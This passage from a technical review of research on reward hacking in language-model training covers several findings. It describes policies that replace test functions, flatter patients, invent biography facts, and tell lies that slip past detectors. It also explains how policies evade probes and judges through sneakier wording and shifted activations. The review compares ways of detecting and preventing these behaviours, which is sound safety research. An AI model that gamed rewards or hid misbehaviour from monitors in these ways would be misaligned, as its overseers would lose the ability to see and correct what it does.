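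Screening was less reliable than penalising at preventing hacking. The policy learned to hack in one of the three screening runs with the probe and two of the three with the judge. Across all the monitors, four screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one penalty run. Screening did less damage to problem-solving, though. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

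### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. The trainer adds a system prompt that encourages or permits the hack during training, then removes it before using the model. The trainer hopes the policy will learn to hack only when the prompt allows it. This resembles the "explaining away" argument for adding a steering vector during the update.

The prompts in *Steering RL Training* ranged from telling the model that passing the tests was its only objective to describing the loophole outright. Without the prompt, some of the resulting models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost every time. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced problem-solving the most.

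*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar trade-off with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning it on data that included hacks. Both penalties and inoculation prompts brought hacking below 20%. The prompts worked faster, but only the penalties let the true success rate recover and keep improving. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout. All these methods relied on some access to the true reward or to labels for hacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about imperfect monitors.

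Inoculation may have another benefit, since Anthropic reported that it makes a model that has learned to hack less likely to become misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, got the highest average misalignment with a prompt that asked the model to hack, which seems to conflict with this. But most of their misalignment rates were low and the error bars were wide, and they draw few conclusions from the comparison.

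### Ten seeds and a weaker probe

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used ten random seeds per setting and added two environments in which the hack isn't a programming trick.

| Environment | What earns reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the test function |
| Medical chat | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion | Sycophancy |
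| Biography | Number of facts (counted double), share that are true, writing quality | Inventing facts |

The standard monitors were the out-of-domain probe and a judge, Qwen3-235B. The judge's prompt described the evaluation and reward hacking in general but did not reveal the loophole. In the coding environment, most runs still hacked despite a penalty from either monitor. Policies trained with the judge's penalty solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, while those trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer.

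The probe's training data probably explains much of the contrast with the December result. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the hack, while this one was trained on out-of-domain examples. When Wong and colleagues used their in-domain probe instead, it again suppressed hacking, both in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its training data and in runs with seven new seeds. With the new seeds, however, the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

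### Random and systematic errors

On labelled coding examples, the out-of-domain probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Wong and colleagues compared these with artificial monitors made by flipping randomly chosen ground-truth labels. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real ones.

This is probably because a policy can't learn to exploit random errors. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of hacks. If the misses are random, every hack has a 10% chance of escaping, however the policy writes it. But if the monitor always misses hacks written in one style, those hacks earn the full reward. Training then makes that style more common, and the monitor's recall falls from 90% towards zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

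With random errors, one can calculate what a hack is worth. A successful hack earns 3.5, and the penalty is 3. Against a 90%-accurate monitor, the expected reward is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

At the point when hacking usually takes off, the policy solves about 35% of problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of all honest attempts, trying to solve the problem earns

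$$0.35 \times 3.5 + 0.65 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

(Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45. Their figure of roughly 1.25 fits a penalty on all honest attempts.)

More generally, for a solve rate $p$ and a monitor with accuracy $a$ on both hacks and honest work, honesty earns more if

$$p > 2(1-a).$$

At 90% accuracy, the policy has to solve more than 20% of problems for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacks. The average solve rate can be misleading, because GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem. On a problem the policy solves only 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns a reward of 0.35 and a hack earns 0.8, so training favours the hack.

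Something like this happened in one of the December runs with a simulated 90%-accurate monitor. A hack the monitor caught earned a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and the few it missed raised the average reward for hacking to 0.8. *Steering RL Training* calculates that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered this average to −0.10.

At 70% accuracy, the calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honesty, so a monitor this inaccurate should fail. It matched the real monitors partly because they also performed badly.

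Systematic errors can also be useful. Penalties from the December probe, which was 80% accurate, prevented hacking in all three runs, while one of the penalty runs with the 90%-accurate simulated monitor learned to hack. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. In that case, some of its false alarms penalised behaviour that would have led to hacks.

### How hard to press

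To measure how much a monitor affects training, Wong and colleagues define monitor reward dominance as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps:

$$\operatorname{avg}_{t_0\to t_{20}}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}|+|r_{\text{correct}}|}\right).$$

Suppose all the code compiles and 20% of rollouts are correct, so the average task reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. If the monitor flags 10% of rollouts at a penalty of 3 each, the average penalty is 0.3. Dividing the average penalty by the average task reward gives a dominance of about 0.27. Doubling the penalty, or flagging twice as many rollouts, raises it to about 0.55.

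At this stage there are hardly any hacks, so nearly all the flagged rollouts are honest. High dominance therefore means that training strongly pressures the policy to avoid false alarms. As a result, the policy can learn to lower the monitor's score before it has learned to hack.

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold and the form of the intervention. A proportional penalty grows with the monitor's score, while a thresholded penalty applies in full to any score above a threshold and not at all below it. Screening gives the least signal because it leaves flagged rollouts out of the update.

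Fewer runs hacked or degenerated in configurations with higher dominance ($r=-0.65$). Small penalties and high thresholds didn't stop the hack at all. Hacking still increased net reward despite the occasional penalty, so the policy could keep hacking without evading the monitor.

With a stronger penalty, proportional and worth up to twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated. In these runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote responses that the monitor scored as innocent, including trivial functions and long stretches of blank lines.

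For example, suppose an honest attempt fails and gets a probe score of 0.3. The maximum penalty is 6, so the attempt earns 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. A function that returns its input unchanged might score 0.03 and earn 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If no rollout in the group solves the problem, GRPO reinforces the function that returns its input.

Degeneration was rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs, two of which used a different reward that gave credit for each test passed. A trainer would notice it quickly because the success rate collapses.

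### What screening does to the update

In the median example, rollout B opens the test file and A solves the problem honestly. Screening B leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The table compares the resulting advantages with those under the other interventions. The proportional penalty uses the probe scores from the previous section, and the thresholded penalty subtracts 1 from B's reward.

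| Rollout | No monitor | Proportional penalty | Thresholded penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest success) | +1.00 | +1.70 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| B (hack) | +1.00 | −0.24 | −0.58 | – |
| C (honest failure) | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| D (honest failure) | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

In Wong and colleagues' version of screening, the KL penalty still applies to B, but its reward has no effect.

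Screening can fail even when the monitor never makes a mistake. In the coding environment, the policy learned to hack in four of ten runs although ground-truth screening removed every hack. This happened because rollouts that solved the problem and also replaced the tests didn't count as hacks, so they kept their full reward, and replacing the tests became more common. When the policy then replaced the tests on problems it couldn't solve, screening removed those rollouts but didn't make them less likely. Fel and colleagues' filter on Countdown was similarly unreliable.

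Screening had an advantage over penalties with the out-of-domain probe because it avoided the shift in the policy's activations. Some runs still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. Screening had no such advantage with judges.

Wong and colleagues recommend using probes to screen rollouts, with a threshold low enough to catch attempted hacks as well as successful ones. But a low threshold is also risky. In one of the December runs, the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts, and most of the rollouts left in the update were then hacks it had missed.

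### Easier problems

Problem difficulty affects hacking even without a monitor. In a group of 16 rollouts, a hack has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only success, but 1 if seven honest rollouts also succeed.

Wong and colleagues tested this with three training sets of 992 problems each, with average starting success rates of 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the policy learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Policies trained on the easiest set also started hacking about 70 steps later and solved about 4 percentage points more test problems than those trained on the hardest.

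Lengthening the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rates or performance, which is good evidence, at least at this scale, that easier problems don't merely delay the hack. Developers can't always use easier problems, though, because the policy learns nothing from a problem it solves every time.

### Medical chat and biographies

For the other two environments, Wong and colleagues lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used the probes to screen instead of penalise, and switched to a more capable judge.

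In medical chat, the original probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. The improved penalty lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level produced by training without the loophole, but performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

This is a surprisingly good result for such a poor probe (AUROC 0.65). On labelled examples, at the improved threshold, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of the others. The policy could apparently still learn after screening removed many of its honest answers.

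The two monitors differed much more in the biography environment. There, the trained policy's detail score depends on how many factual claims it makes, and correctness is the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
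| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the improved probe. The probe missed most of the hacks that emerged during training. The lower threshold and the more capable judge were both critical to the result. A larger judge may also know more about the people in the biographies than the 4-billion-parameter policy, though Wong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

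The study's performance measure hides much of the damage from invented facts because it is the sum of the three scores and a readability penalty. The policy trained with no monitor gets 1.46 on this measure, while the policy trained with the improved judge gets only 1.25, though its correctness is about three times as high. That correctness is still well below the 0.49 achieved without the loophole.

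In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues said that better monitor design reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0% across seeds. In the later version, they claim that some interventions reduced it to pre-training levels. They also conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, which is hard to reconcile with the reported result for the improved medical judge.

### Does a probe beat a text judge?

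The biography result favours the judge, but judges have a weakness similar to that of probes. In the coding environment, training against a judge led policies to present their hacks as more legitimate than they were, even though the judge's instructions warned it not to trust explanations in the response.

Static tests didn't predict which judge would withstand this pressure. On labelled coding examples, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 each had about 85% accuracy and 67% recall. Policies trained with Qwen's penalties solved 12.7% of problems, while those trained with GLM's solved 19.4%. More capable judges generally did better, but Wong and colleagues caution that they tested only a few. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

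A developer who audits a policy with a second text judge could miss many of the hacks that fooled the first. In three runs against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, dropped by between 30% and 34% on the same policies' rollouts.

A more basic objection to probes in an environment like this one is that a simple text search could find every coding hack, because each contains a new definition of the test function. Fitting a probe to the hack also requires labelled examples, and here the labels come from running the real tests. A trainer who can run those tests on every rollout has little reason to train a probe to predict the result.

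Reinforcement learning may also favour hacks that are easy to see. It can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a small model is more likely to sample a crude shortcut than an elaborate imitation of honest work. Even crude hacks can be hard to learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Larger models may sample subtler hacks, so results from a 4-billion-parameter policy could understate the value of probes.

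These objections don't apply when the text alone doesn't settle the question, as in the earlier examples of code recalled from memory and a biased résumé screener. A probe might still help there. The coding, medical and biography experiments don't test such cases, because someone with the right tests or reference answers can identify each hack from the output.

A probe could also be a useful second monitor if its errors differ from the judge's. On labelled coding examples, the Qwen judge caught 67% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the out-of-domain probe caught 51% with a rate of 9.6%. If their errors were independent, flagging a rollout whenever either monitor did would catch

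$$1 - 0.33 \times 0.49 \approx 84\%$$

of hacks and flag about 13% of honest rollouts. Lowering the probe's own threshold to catch 88% would flag nearly 40%. Wong and colleagues tested probes and judges separately, so it remains unknown how independent their errors are, or whether they would stay that way once a policy trained against both.

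## Whether the probe still works after training

Training changes the activations that a probe reads, but the probe usually stays the same. If the probe's score falls, the policy may have stopped hacking, it may have found wording that the probe misclassifies, or its activations may have shifted so that the same hack scores lower. A developer who plans to keep using the probe as a monitor needs to know which of these happened.

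### The two parts of the gradient

Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the probe's score when the current policy, with weights $\theta$, processes rollout $y$. The expected penalty is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s_\theta(x,y)$ over all possible rollouts. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(x,y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{changes which rollouts the policy samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of a fixed rollout}}.$$

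The first part is an ordinary policy gradient with the probe's score in place of the reward. A step against this gradient makes high-scoring rollouts less likely. The second part holds the text fixed and changes the activations the model computes on it. Fel and colleagues give the same decomposition for a penalty summed over tokens.

Suppose a policy hacks with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.3$ and is penalized by the probe's score. The probe always scores honest rollouts 0 and scores hacks $0.9 - \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a second weight that starts at 0 and affects only the activations the probe reads. The expected penalty is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Its derivative is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.189$ with respect to $\theta$ and $-0.3$ with respect to $\varphi$. Lowering $\theta$ reduces the penalty by making the policy hack less, but raising $\varphi$ to 0.9 removes the penalty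 while the policy still hacks 30% of the time. In this example, the penalty initially falls faster when $\varphi$ rises than when $\theta$ falls by the same amount.

Detaching the score makes the derivative with respect to $\varphi$ zero, so the penalty no longer pushes that weight.

However, the probe's input can still change when it is detached, because in a real network the same weights determine both the policy's output and the activations the probe reads. If lowering $\theta$ also shifted the hack's activations towards the honest side, the hack's score would fall even though the gradient did not include that effect. The task reward and the KL penalty change these weights too, so the activations would change even without a probe penalty.

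| Reader and score | Penalty changes which rollouts the policy samples | Penalty's gradient acts on the score of fixed text | Score of fixed text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current policy, detached | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen reader | Yes | No | No |

### Misjudged text and shifted activations

Wong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy writes hacks that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the policy's activations change so that the probe gives a lower score to text it would once have flagged.

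Scoring the same rollout on both the policy's and the initial model's activations, as described earlier, separates the two. The policy's score minus the initial model's is the representation drift. Suppose that hacks early in training score 0.90 and that a hack from step 300 scores 0.35 on the policy's own activations. When the initial model processes the same text, its activations score 0.60. The drift is

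$$0.35 - 0.60 = -0.25.$$

The rest of the fall, from 0.90 to 0.60, comes from the text. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for their out-of-domain coding probe at 0.48. At that threshold, this hack would still be detectable from the initial model's activations but not from the policy's own.

A probe can still work despite negative drift. If honest rollouts also drop by 0.25, the probe ranks rollouts as well as before and only needs a lower threshold. The average drift could also be zero while hacks score lower and honest rollouts score higher, which would be much worse. A drift figure is therefore most useful when the trainer computes it separately for hacks and honest rollouts.

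Wong and colleagues' coding runs had both kinds of evasion, in the same order each time. Under a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks that the probe misjudged. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, so this drift can't explain why hacking took off in those runs. The final checkpoint contains both effects, so we can't tell from it alone which came first.

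### Does the penalty cause the drift?

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks with deception probes. They attributed drift to reinforcement learning in general, with or without a probe penalty. They also report that training against a probe can produce honest policies if the probe penalty and the KL penalty are both strong enough.

The gradient supports their view of drift. All the rollouts in a group come from the same weights, so comparing their scores shows which texts score lower, but not which weight changes would lower the score of a given text. A detached penalty therefore cannot directly reward drift.

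Wong and colleagues disagree and report that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a policy to shift its activations. They ran the probe on the current policy and detached the probe's score, so no gradient passed through the score.

| Intervention in the coding environment | Mean drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, out-of-domain probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Penalty, in-domain probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
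| Penalty, in-domain probe, repeated seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Screening with a probe | None | – |

The repeated seeds come from the three runs that supplied the in-domain probe's examples of hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match a training run very closely to prevent evasion completely. It isn't obvious why the seed would matter, because it mainly sets the order of the training data, and a run with a penalty soon diverges from the original run. With only three repeated seeds, the result needs replication.

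They also found more drift when the penalty was large relative to the rest of the early reward. The correlation was weak ($r=-0.24$), so the penalty's relative size accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) likewise found that a policy can shift its activations to evade a probe when the probe supplies most of the reward.

One of the Atlas's authors has replied that the two projects observed the same phenomenon but that Wong and colleagues misread its cause. On this account, reinforcement learning makes the model produce hacks and then trains it on them, which changes how it represents hacking. A deception probe would then score hacks lower because the model no longer represents them as deceptive.

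The author tested this in Wong and colleagues' environment, measuring drift at layer 22, the layer their coding probe reads. The author also gave the models a 20-question quiz on whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation.

| Model | Drift | Quiz answers accepting the override |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning, probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
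| Fine-tuned on rollouts from the policies that evaded the probe | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on sneaky hacks that the initial model wrote when prompted | −0.13 | 10 |

Two-thirds of the drift appeared without a penalty, which is good evidence for the Atlas's claim about reinforcement learning in general. Fine-tuning on text, which involves no probe or reward, reproduced all the drift. This result is even more informative because it shows that training on the text alone can move the activations this far.

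But the penalty still seems to matter, because it influences which text the policy learns from. The author notes that the penalised policy wrote sneakier hacks. In one example, it defined a fake test function that ran the code and printed a plausible result, while a policy trained without the penalty left a comment marking its code as a placeholder. A detached penalty can thus cause drift indirectly, through the first part of the gradient. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether to call the result learning to fool the probe.

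The location of the drift doesn't settle whether the policy learned to target the probe. The drift was largest at the layer that the penalty used, which might suggest targeting. But the author argues that because this layer also separated honest from deceptive text best before training, a general change in how the model represents deception should be most visible there. Layer 27 also shifted a lot, by similar amounts in the unpenalised policy and the fine-tuned models.

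Two of Wong and colleagues' results are harder for the author's account to explain. With new seeds, the in-domain probe largely suppressed hacking, so the policy had few hacks to learn from, yet drift was largest there. The screening runs showed no drift, even though some of their policies learned to hack. This may be because the hacks that got past the probe already scored low on the initial model's activations, so their scores had little room to fall. The new-seed result has no such easy explanation. The author's follow-up was quick and informal, so a controlled comparison of drift with and without a penalty, on the same transcripts and over many seeds, would be valuable.

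### Evasion without drift

A policy can evade a detector even if the detector never reads the policy's activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, report all their detector results on the original model's activations. Drift in the policy's activations can't affect these scores, so any evasion must come from the text the policy writes.

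They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no, although the system prompt describes the incident.

A logistic probe trained on 5% of the data helps label the rest. A lie that the probe misses is worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These values imitate cheap human labellers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the probe flags it. They give an undetected lie a 73% chance of being preferred to a truthful answer. (Cundy and Gleave report 5% for a detected lie, but their formula gives 12%.) A reward model trained on these preferences supplies the reward for GRPO. The main policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

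How often the policies lied depended heavily on the detector's recall. When recall was below roughly 70 to 75%, policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. In one example, a policy trained with a detector that had 95% recall lied 8% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained with a detector that had 57% recall.

A simple calculation shows that these policies had learned which lies the detector misses. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies at random, the average value of a lie is

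$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

An average lie is worth more than the truth, which is worth 1, only if $t$ is below one third. At $t = 0.7$ an average lie is worth −0.1, so a policy that couldn't predict the detector's mistakes should have told the truth. These values are approximate because the policy trained on a learned reward model, but the gap between −0.1 and 1 is large.

Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with DPO, and for realistic detectors these lied less than 25% of the time. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to each question, so training can find wording that gets past the detector. DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it safer here, but it lacks the exploration that developers usually want from reinforcement learning.

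The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. With a detector that caught 91%, $\beta$ had a much smaller effect. At $\beta = 0.001$, every answer followed the same template, beginning with a note about caution and then "Initial reports suggest". At the default of 0.1, answers were varied and fluent.

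Wong and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ in all their runs, which may have contributed to the evasion they observed, though the rewards in the two projects are on different scales. A KL penalty constrains the policy's output probabilities but does not directly constrain its activations, so it is a better defence against evasive wording than against drift. It also depends on the reference model being honest.

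The detector remained somewhat useful even for the most deceptive policies. Most of the undetected lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may need fewer examples to learn a detector's weaknesses. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards, policies generally lied more at the same detection rate. Their experiments cover only one dataset and start from models already trained to be honest.

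### Moved, erased or encoded nonlinearly

If the probe's score has fallen but the text is still clearly a hack, the concept inside the model may have moved to another direction, disappeared from the layer, or remained in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Fel and colleagues describe all three possibilities.

Consider activations with two numbers and a probe that reads the first.

| State of the layer | Activations with the concept | Activations without it | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
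|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Works | Works | Works |
| Moved | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | Fails | Works | Works |
| Encoded nonlinearly | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Erased | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the nonlinear case, both groups have the same mean, (0, 0). Their covariances differ:

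$$\Sigma_{\text{with}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{without}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two numbers have the same sign when the concept is present and opposite signs when it is absent. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers, and its AUROC on these four points is 0.5 whatever the weights. Multiplying the two numbers separates the groups perfectly, because the product is 1 with the concept and −1 without it.

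The rest of the network can use this code too. A later layer can compute the absolute value of the sum with two ReLU units. This value is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe on that layer would work again.

Fel and colleagues observed all three outcomes in image classifiers. Their training images paired each type of bird with one type of background, so the background predicted the label perfectly and training kept rewarding its use. When they penalised a fixed background direction, the network began encoding the background along another direction. Some penalties multiply the direction's influence on the output by how strongly it is present in the activation. The network can satisfy these by no longer encoding the background, and in some runs it did.

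The nonlinear encoding appeared with LEACE, an erasure method that removes the difference between the two groups' means. At the layer where LEACE was applied, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Both linear detectors recovered within two layers.

An analysis of a small linear network explains why a concept moves to a new direction when an intervention blocks the original one. The network's errors still correlate with the missing concept, so the gradient immediately rebuilds it along the direction that the output layer already uses for other features. Because the new encoding overlaps with useful information, removing the concept again can also hurt task performance.

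One countermeasure is to keep finding the new direction and blocking it too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small nonlinear network, updating the blocked direction at different intervals. When they waited 20 steps or more between updates, the concept returned in a form that a linear probe could read. When they updated every 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a small neural network still recovered the concept nearly perfectly. The model was still using the concept, since its accuracy after a new erasure was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. This result is a reason for caution about frequent refitting, but it comes from one seed of a toy model, and the experiment erased directions instead of penalising them.

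### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues use five levels of monitoring to clarify what it means for a concept to still be detectable. Each level lets the developer change one more part of the original linear probe.

| Level | What the developer uses | What it can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | A concept that the original weights still pick up |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has moved |
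| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept encoded nonlinearly |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | A concept missing from the original layer or easier to read elsewhere |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Behaviour visible in the text |

Success at level 5 does not show whether the concept is still readable inside the trained model, because a text judge may detect a hack even after every internal probe has failed.

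In the language-model experiments, the original probe often lost accuracy, but a new linear probe usually recovered it. The two Countdown rows give balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), and the other three give AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

| Training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, attached score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
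| Countdown, other probe penalties | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, attached score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, detached reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Sycophancy, preference training | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Fel and colleagues measured the Countdown probe, which detects calls to open the forbidden file, after 150 updates. The harmfulness figures come from 50 updates with one seed. In the sycophancy experiment, they used DPO and penalised how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction.

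The attached scores damaged the original probe by far the most. Refitting the harmfulness probe during training, as Libon and colleagues do, didn't protect the original one. To isolate the effect of the gradient, Fel and colleagues started with a loss based on a frozen model and added a penalty through a fixed probe on the policy's own activations. Adding the penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

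The Countdown results also support the Atlas's point about ordinary drift. One of the other penalties used a separate model's activations, so the policy's own activations never affected the reward, yet the original probe still lost about 10 points of accuracy. Scoring with a separate model protects the reward from drift, but an old probe on the policy may still lose accuracy.

Longer training with an attached score made the original harmfulness probe less accurate. After 400 updates, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control model trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign of the nonlinear encoding found in the image classifiers.

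In these long runs, the penalty also stopped applying to some tokens. It ignored tokens whose activations had grown to more than twice their normal size, and training through the probe increased the size of the activations until some tokens crossed that limit. A low probe loss could then mean that these tokens were no longer penalized.

How far a concept direction moves is a poor test of whether a probe still works. When the reward came from a frozen reader, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness in Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen. The logistic probe in that example subtracted the second number from the first, and the concept added (2, 0) to the activation. If training changes this shift to (1, −1), the concept direction rotates by 45 degrees, but the concept still raises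 the probe's score by 2.

New probes can recover the signal, which is encouraging, but these tests mostly use text that the trained models did not generate. In Countdown, Fel and colleagues ran the trained policies over rollouts from the initial model, and the harmfulness tests used answers from an existing dataset. A new probe can therefore succeed because the trained model's activations still distinguish familiar hacks, but it may do worse on a new kind of hack that the trained policy produces. Wong and colleagues score text from the training runs, which may partly explain why their findings on detached penalties are less favourable.

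### Checks a developer can run

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used in training. If the monitors are probes, the held-out probe needs training examples or a layer that give it different weaknesses. A nearby layer may not be different enough. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes on other layers lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. The held-out monitor also stops being fully independent if it influences any training decision, such as which checkpoint to release.

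To measure drift, the developer can save labelled hacks and honest rollouts before training and run each checkpoint on them. The developer should also run the initial model on new rollouts, because the saved examples can't show whether the policy has changed how it words its hacks. The same measurements should be made on a run without the probe penalty. Otherwise, the developer might attribute a drift of −0.25 entirely to the penalty, even if −0.17 would have appeared anyway.

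If the original probe has deteriorated, a new linear probe should be fitted and tested on held-out examples, including recent rollouts from the trained policy labeled by the real tests or by people. A nonlinear probe should be compared with the same type of probe on the initial model, since a more flexible classifier often performs slightly better than a linear one anyway. Testing later layers is especially useful after an erasure, because the model may have converted nonlinearly encoded information back into a linear form.

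None of these probe tests measures how often the policy misbehaves. To measure that, the developer has to run the policy on tasks with hidden tests, planted loopholes or harmful requests, and check the outputs without using the training probe. In Fel and colleagues' Countdown runs, the policies almost never opened the forbidden file, though new probes could still recognise old attempts to open it. With an attached score, the original probe performed close to chance, so a developer who looked only at its accuracy could have wrongly concluded that training had hidden the hack rather than removed it.

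## Steering the model while it generates training samples

Steering during sampling can produce rollouts that the policy would almost never generate on its own, such as a solution to a hard problem or an explanation in simple language. But the developer usually wants to improve the unsteered model, so the update has to account for the fact that the rollouts came from the steered one.

### Four combinations of sampling and updating

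With the vector on, a layer's output $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$ at every token, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Multiplying the resulting next-token probabilities over a whole output gives a distribution of its own,

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \tilde\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The steered policy has the same weights as the plain policy $\pi_\theta$ but assigns different probabilities to outputs. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the distribution that the update is changing. The trainer can turn the vector on or off separately for each step.

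| Vector while sampling | Vector during the update | Policy that the update improves | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Plain | Yes |
| On | On | Steered | Yes |
| On | Off | Plain | No |
| Off | On | Steered | No |

Keeping the vector on throughout needs no correction, because this is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the steered policy, but it doesn't directly optimise the unsteered policy. Suppose a useful token has probability 0.6 with steering and 0.2 without, so the vector multiplies its odds by six. If training raises the steered probability to 0.95 and the factor stays at six, the unsteered probability will be 0.76. In a real network the factor can change during training, so the unsteered model could end up much better or much worse than this.

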